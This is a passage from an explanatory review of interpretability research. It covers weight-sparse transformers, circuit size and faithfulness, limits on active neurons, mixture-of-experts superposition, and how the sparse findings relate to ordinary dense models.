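Gao and colleagues then varied the width while keeping the number of layers the same. Their models had between 7.4 million and 1.9 billion weights in total, of which 0.9 million to 14.8 million were nonzero. With the number of nonzero weights fixed, wider models predicted code better and had smaller circuits. Allowing more nonzero weights at the same width also improved prediction but made the circuits larger.

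A wider model has to spread the same connections over more neurons. In this invented example, the width of the residual stream doubles and the MLP keeps four neurons per dimension:

| | Narrower model | Wider model |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Neurons in one MLP | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Possible connections | 8.4 million | 33.6 million |
| Nonzero connections | 81,920 | 81,920 |
| Average connections per neuron | 20 | 10 |
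| Connections per neuron if the MLP were dense | 2,048 | 4,096 |

The wider model can still be more capable with the same number of connections because it has more possible connections to choose from, so the choice can hold more information. Specifying which 1 million of 10 million weights are nonzero takes about 4.7 million bits, while specifying 1 million out of 1 billion takes about 11.4 million.

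Part of the drop in circuit size may come from how Gao and colleagues count edges. Their method removes nodes, not edges, so a circuit includes every nonzero weight between the remaining nodes. If it keeps ten neurons and the 40 coordinates they read, the circuit has 400 edges in a dense model, even if only 15 matter, but far fewer in a sparse model, where most of those weights are zero. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights would have fewer edges among the same number of nodes, so its circuits could shrink without using fewer neurons.

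Other measures of cleanness gave less consistent results. Gao and colleagues tested whether each node in a circuit could work with only two values, as it could if it only indicated whether a feature was present. Wider models with the same number of nonzero weights tended to do better on this test, though the results were very noisy. But at a fixed width, models with more nonzero weights also tended to do better, even though their circuits were larger.

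Longer training generally made the circuits larger too, although it improved the models' predictions. This is evidence against the idea that circuits become cleaner with enough training, at least for models of this kind.

### The circuit for closing a string

The circuit for matching quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine edges, few enough for Gao and colleagues to trace completely. It works in three steps:

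1. At the opening quotation mark, the first MLP uses two neurons to write to two coordinates of the residual stream. One coordinate is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head in layer 10 looks for tokens where the first coordinate is positive, so it attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second coordinate from that token. A positive value raises the score of a closing double mark, and a negative value raises the score of a closing single mark.

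The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them. In a dense model with a width of 2,048, a single neuron has 4,096 connections. Gao and colleagues think someone could have found this circuit by following the connections, without starting from the task.

The coordinate that carries the head's output also has a consistent meaning outside the task. In ordinary code, it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. The researchers chose it as an especially good example, and not every node in the circuit is this clean.

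They examined only two other circuits by hand, and picked all three because they looked simple. Even so, the one for counting brackets was harder to trace. Its main components have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the researchers left out another 59 neurons and attention channels, which have 1,217 more. They also found that two successive attention layers wrote nearly the same signal to the same coordinate, and that the second could be replaced by a scaled copy of the first with little loss in performance. So limiting connections reduces redundancy but doesn't eliminate it.

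### Whether the small circuits are real

A search that can switch off any combination of nodes may find a circuit that the full model doesn't use. In *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained sparse models on children's stories and searched for circuits in much the same way, but measured circuit size by counting nodes, which avoids the problem with counting edges. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. These results support the comparison between sparse and dense models, but they don't show how much of the effect of width comes from counting edges.

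Drori then tested the search on a nonsense task. The prompts began with phrases such as "when Rita went to the store", and the circuit had to continue with "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. A circuit for the sensible version, which chooses between "she" and "he", needed about ten nodes.

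Some circuits for real tasks were misleading as well. In a simplified version of IOI, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people. The search used only prompts with one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person's gender. Many circuits did this, and they nearly always failed when both people had the same gender. The full model was right in 81% of those cases, so it must have used a different method.

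Drori attributes the problem to the search rather than to sparse training. Unlike the original study, Drori set removed activations to zero instead of their average, which usually gave much smaller circuits and may have made the problem worse. But the problem could also affect the comparison between widths. A wider model gives the search more nodes to combine, so the search might find a smaller circuit even if the model's own mechanism hasn't changed.

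The circuits that Gao and colleagues checked by hand are more convincing because the circuits predicted mistakes by the full model. The bracket circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding tokens. If this description is right, a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model did make this mistake, and the mistake became more likely as the signal weakened.

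Another test examines individual weights without searching for circuits. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set single nonzero weights to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". To test each rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, using text that the language model hadn't seen. A rule passed if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered no more than 25%.

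Reliable rules existed for 15% of the nonzero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models and 9.6% in one of Drori's, compared with 1.5% in a dense version of Drori's model and 0.4% in the 70-million-parameter Pythia. Sparse training therefore seems to produce cleaner parts as well as circuits that are easier to find, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable short explanation. The study didn't test the effect of width.

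### Limiting active neurons instead of connections

Another way to constrain a wide model is to limit how many neurons it can use at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained 35 small transformers on simple stories written by GPT-4. All had a residual stream of 256 dimensions, but the number of neurons in each MLP ranged from 256 to 16,384. In most of the models, each MLP kept only its 8, 16, 32 or 64 most active neurons for each token and set the others to zero. The rest had no such limit.

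The loss L of all 35 models roughly followed the formula

L = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

where M is the number of neurons per dimension of the stream and K is the number that can be active (presumably the whole layer in models without a limit). Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%. Making the MLP about 2.3 times as wide offsets this, so extra width can pay for a much stricter limit.

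Korznikov and colleagues measured how interpretable the neurons were by having GPT-4o-mini describe 100 random neurons in a model from the text that activated them most. GPT-4o-mini then used each description to predict which of 20 new passages would activate the neuron. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Neurons per MLP | Limit on active neurons | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | None | 0.565 |
| 1,024 | None | 0.605 |
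| 8,192 | None | 0.667 |
| 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

The first three rows are among the few direct measurements of what extra neurons do in otherwise identical dense language models. The scores rose with width, although the confidence intervals of neighbouring rows overlap. In the Pythia models, by contrast, random neurons seemed to become less selective with size. The difference may be because simple stories contain relatively few features, so the widest model may have begun to run out of new ones. That would make it more like the toy networks with a fixed list of features, where larger layers had more monosemantic neurons.

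Limiting the number of active neurons had about twice the effect of making the dense MLP 32 times as wide. This fits the idea that spare capacity makes neurons cleaner mainly when the model can't use them all at once. Korznikov and colleagues scored only one of the limited models, so the table doesn't show whether width makes neurons cleaner under a fixed limit.

The circuits in the limited model were small as well. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give "eat" at least 95% of the probability it had in the full model. Circuits for 14 of 15 other prompts met the same standard with 50 neurons or fewer, and the median was 12. But each circuit explains one prediction, and a circuit for a whole task might need many more neurons.

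Korznikov and colleagues also tested the reverse, reducing capacity while keeping the function fixed. They trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate an 8,192-neuron MLP from the limited model. Each original neuron corresponded mainly to about 20 neurons in the smaller MLP, and each of those combined about 150 of the original neurons. One neuron in the smaller MLP responded to parts of the body, expressions of time and two other unrelated patterns.

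The smaller MLP computed the same function with fewer neurons, and those neurons were much more polysemantic, as the theory of superposition predicts. However, the smaller MLP also had no limit on how many neurons could be active. A dense MLP with all 8,192 neurons might have mixed the features too, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of capacity.

### Adding capacity as separate experts

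Many large language models use only part of their capacity for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several MLPs, called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to only a few of them. Adding experts makes the model larger without increasing the number of neurons that process a token.

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, adapted Elhage and colleagues' recovery network to mixture-of-experts models. They gave it 100 features and 20 dimensions, either in a single dense network or divided among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense network represented the most features per dimension, and the number fell as experts were added. Features in different experts can't interfere with each other, because each expert has its own space.

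Splitting the network into experts reduced superposition, but it also made feature recovery less accurate than in the dense network at every level of sparsity. This gap shrank as the number of experts grew. The total number of dimensions stayed at 20, so the experiment divided existing capacity instead of adding more.

In a second experiment, Chaudhari and colleagues did add capacity by increasing the number of experts until there were as many as features, while keeping each expert the same size and using one expert per input. The loss fell, the features generally overlapped less, and one expert usually represented the most important feature more cleanly. But these networks had only two or three features and one or two dimensions per expert. The researchers warn that the results may not carry over to real mixture-of-experts models, where the routing and features are much more complicated.

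Experts can also make features both cleaner and more duplicated. Chaudhari and colleagues describe an ideal network with one expert for every combination of features that can occur together. If there are 100 features and exactly two are present at a time, it needs 4,950 experts. None of them has any superposition, because each represents only two features. But every feature appears in 99 experts, so a complete account of how the network handles one feature would have to cover 99 copies.

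### What carries over to ordinary models

Some tasks don't need a large circuit. In the sparse models, nine connections are enough to match quotation marks almost perfectly, so if a dense model uses far more, the task's complexity isn't the reason. But this result doesn't establish whether a dense model contains the same compact mechanism in a more tangled form.

There is some evidence that dense models use mechanisms similar to the sparse model's. Dense models of similar ability also closed long nested lists incorrectly, as they would if they averaged the same signal. Gao and colleagues then trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with linear maps that translated each layer's activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's coordinate for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted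 string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit for a different task had a weaker effect.

The individual parts of circuits in dense and sparse models seem to match poorly. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse versions of one transformer to choose steps in simple logical proofs. The circuits' connections overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than by chance. The overlap between their ten most important attention heads looked high, but it fell sharply when the researchers broke ties between equally important heads at random. This doesn't rule out a shared algorithm, since the same mechanism can form in different places in separately trained models.

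Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of similar ability, largely because current chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. They also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still lists this as an unsolved problem. In harder tasks, concepts remained spread over several nodes that also had other functions. Gao and colleagues suggest that much wider models might fix this, but a small amount of superposition may simply be useful.

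The main difficulty in applying the sparse experiments to ordinary dense models is that doubling a dense model's width doubles both its neurons and the connections of each one. In the sparse experiments, adding neurons while keeping the number of connections fixed made circuits smaller, while adding connections at the same width made them larger. Gao and colleagues did not report circuit sizes for dense models of different widths, so their results can't show which effect would be stronger.
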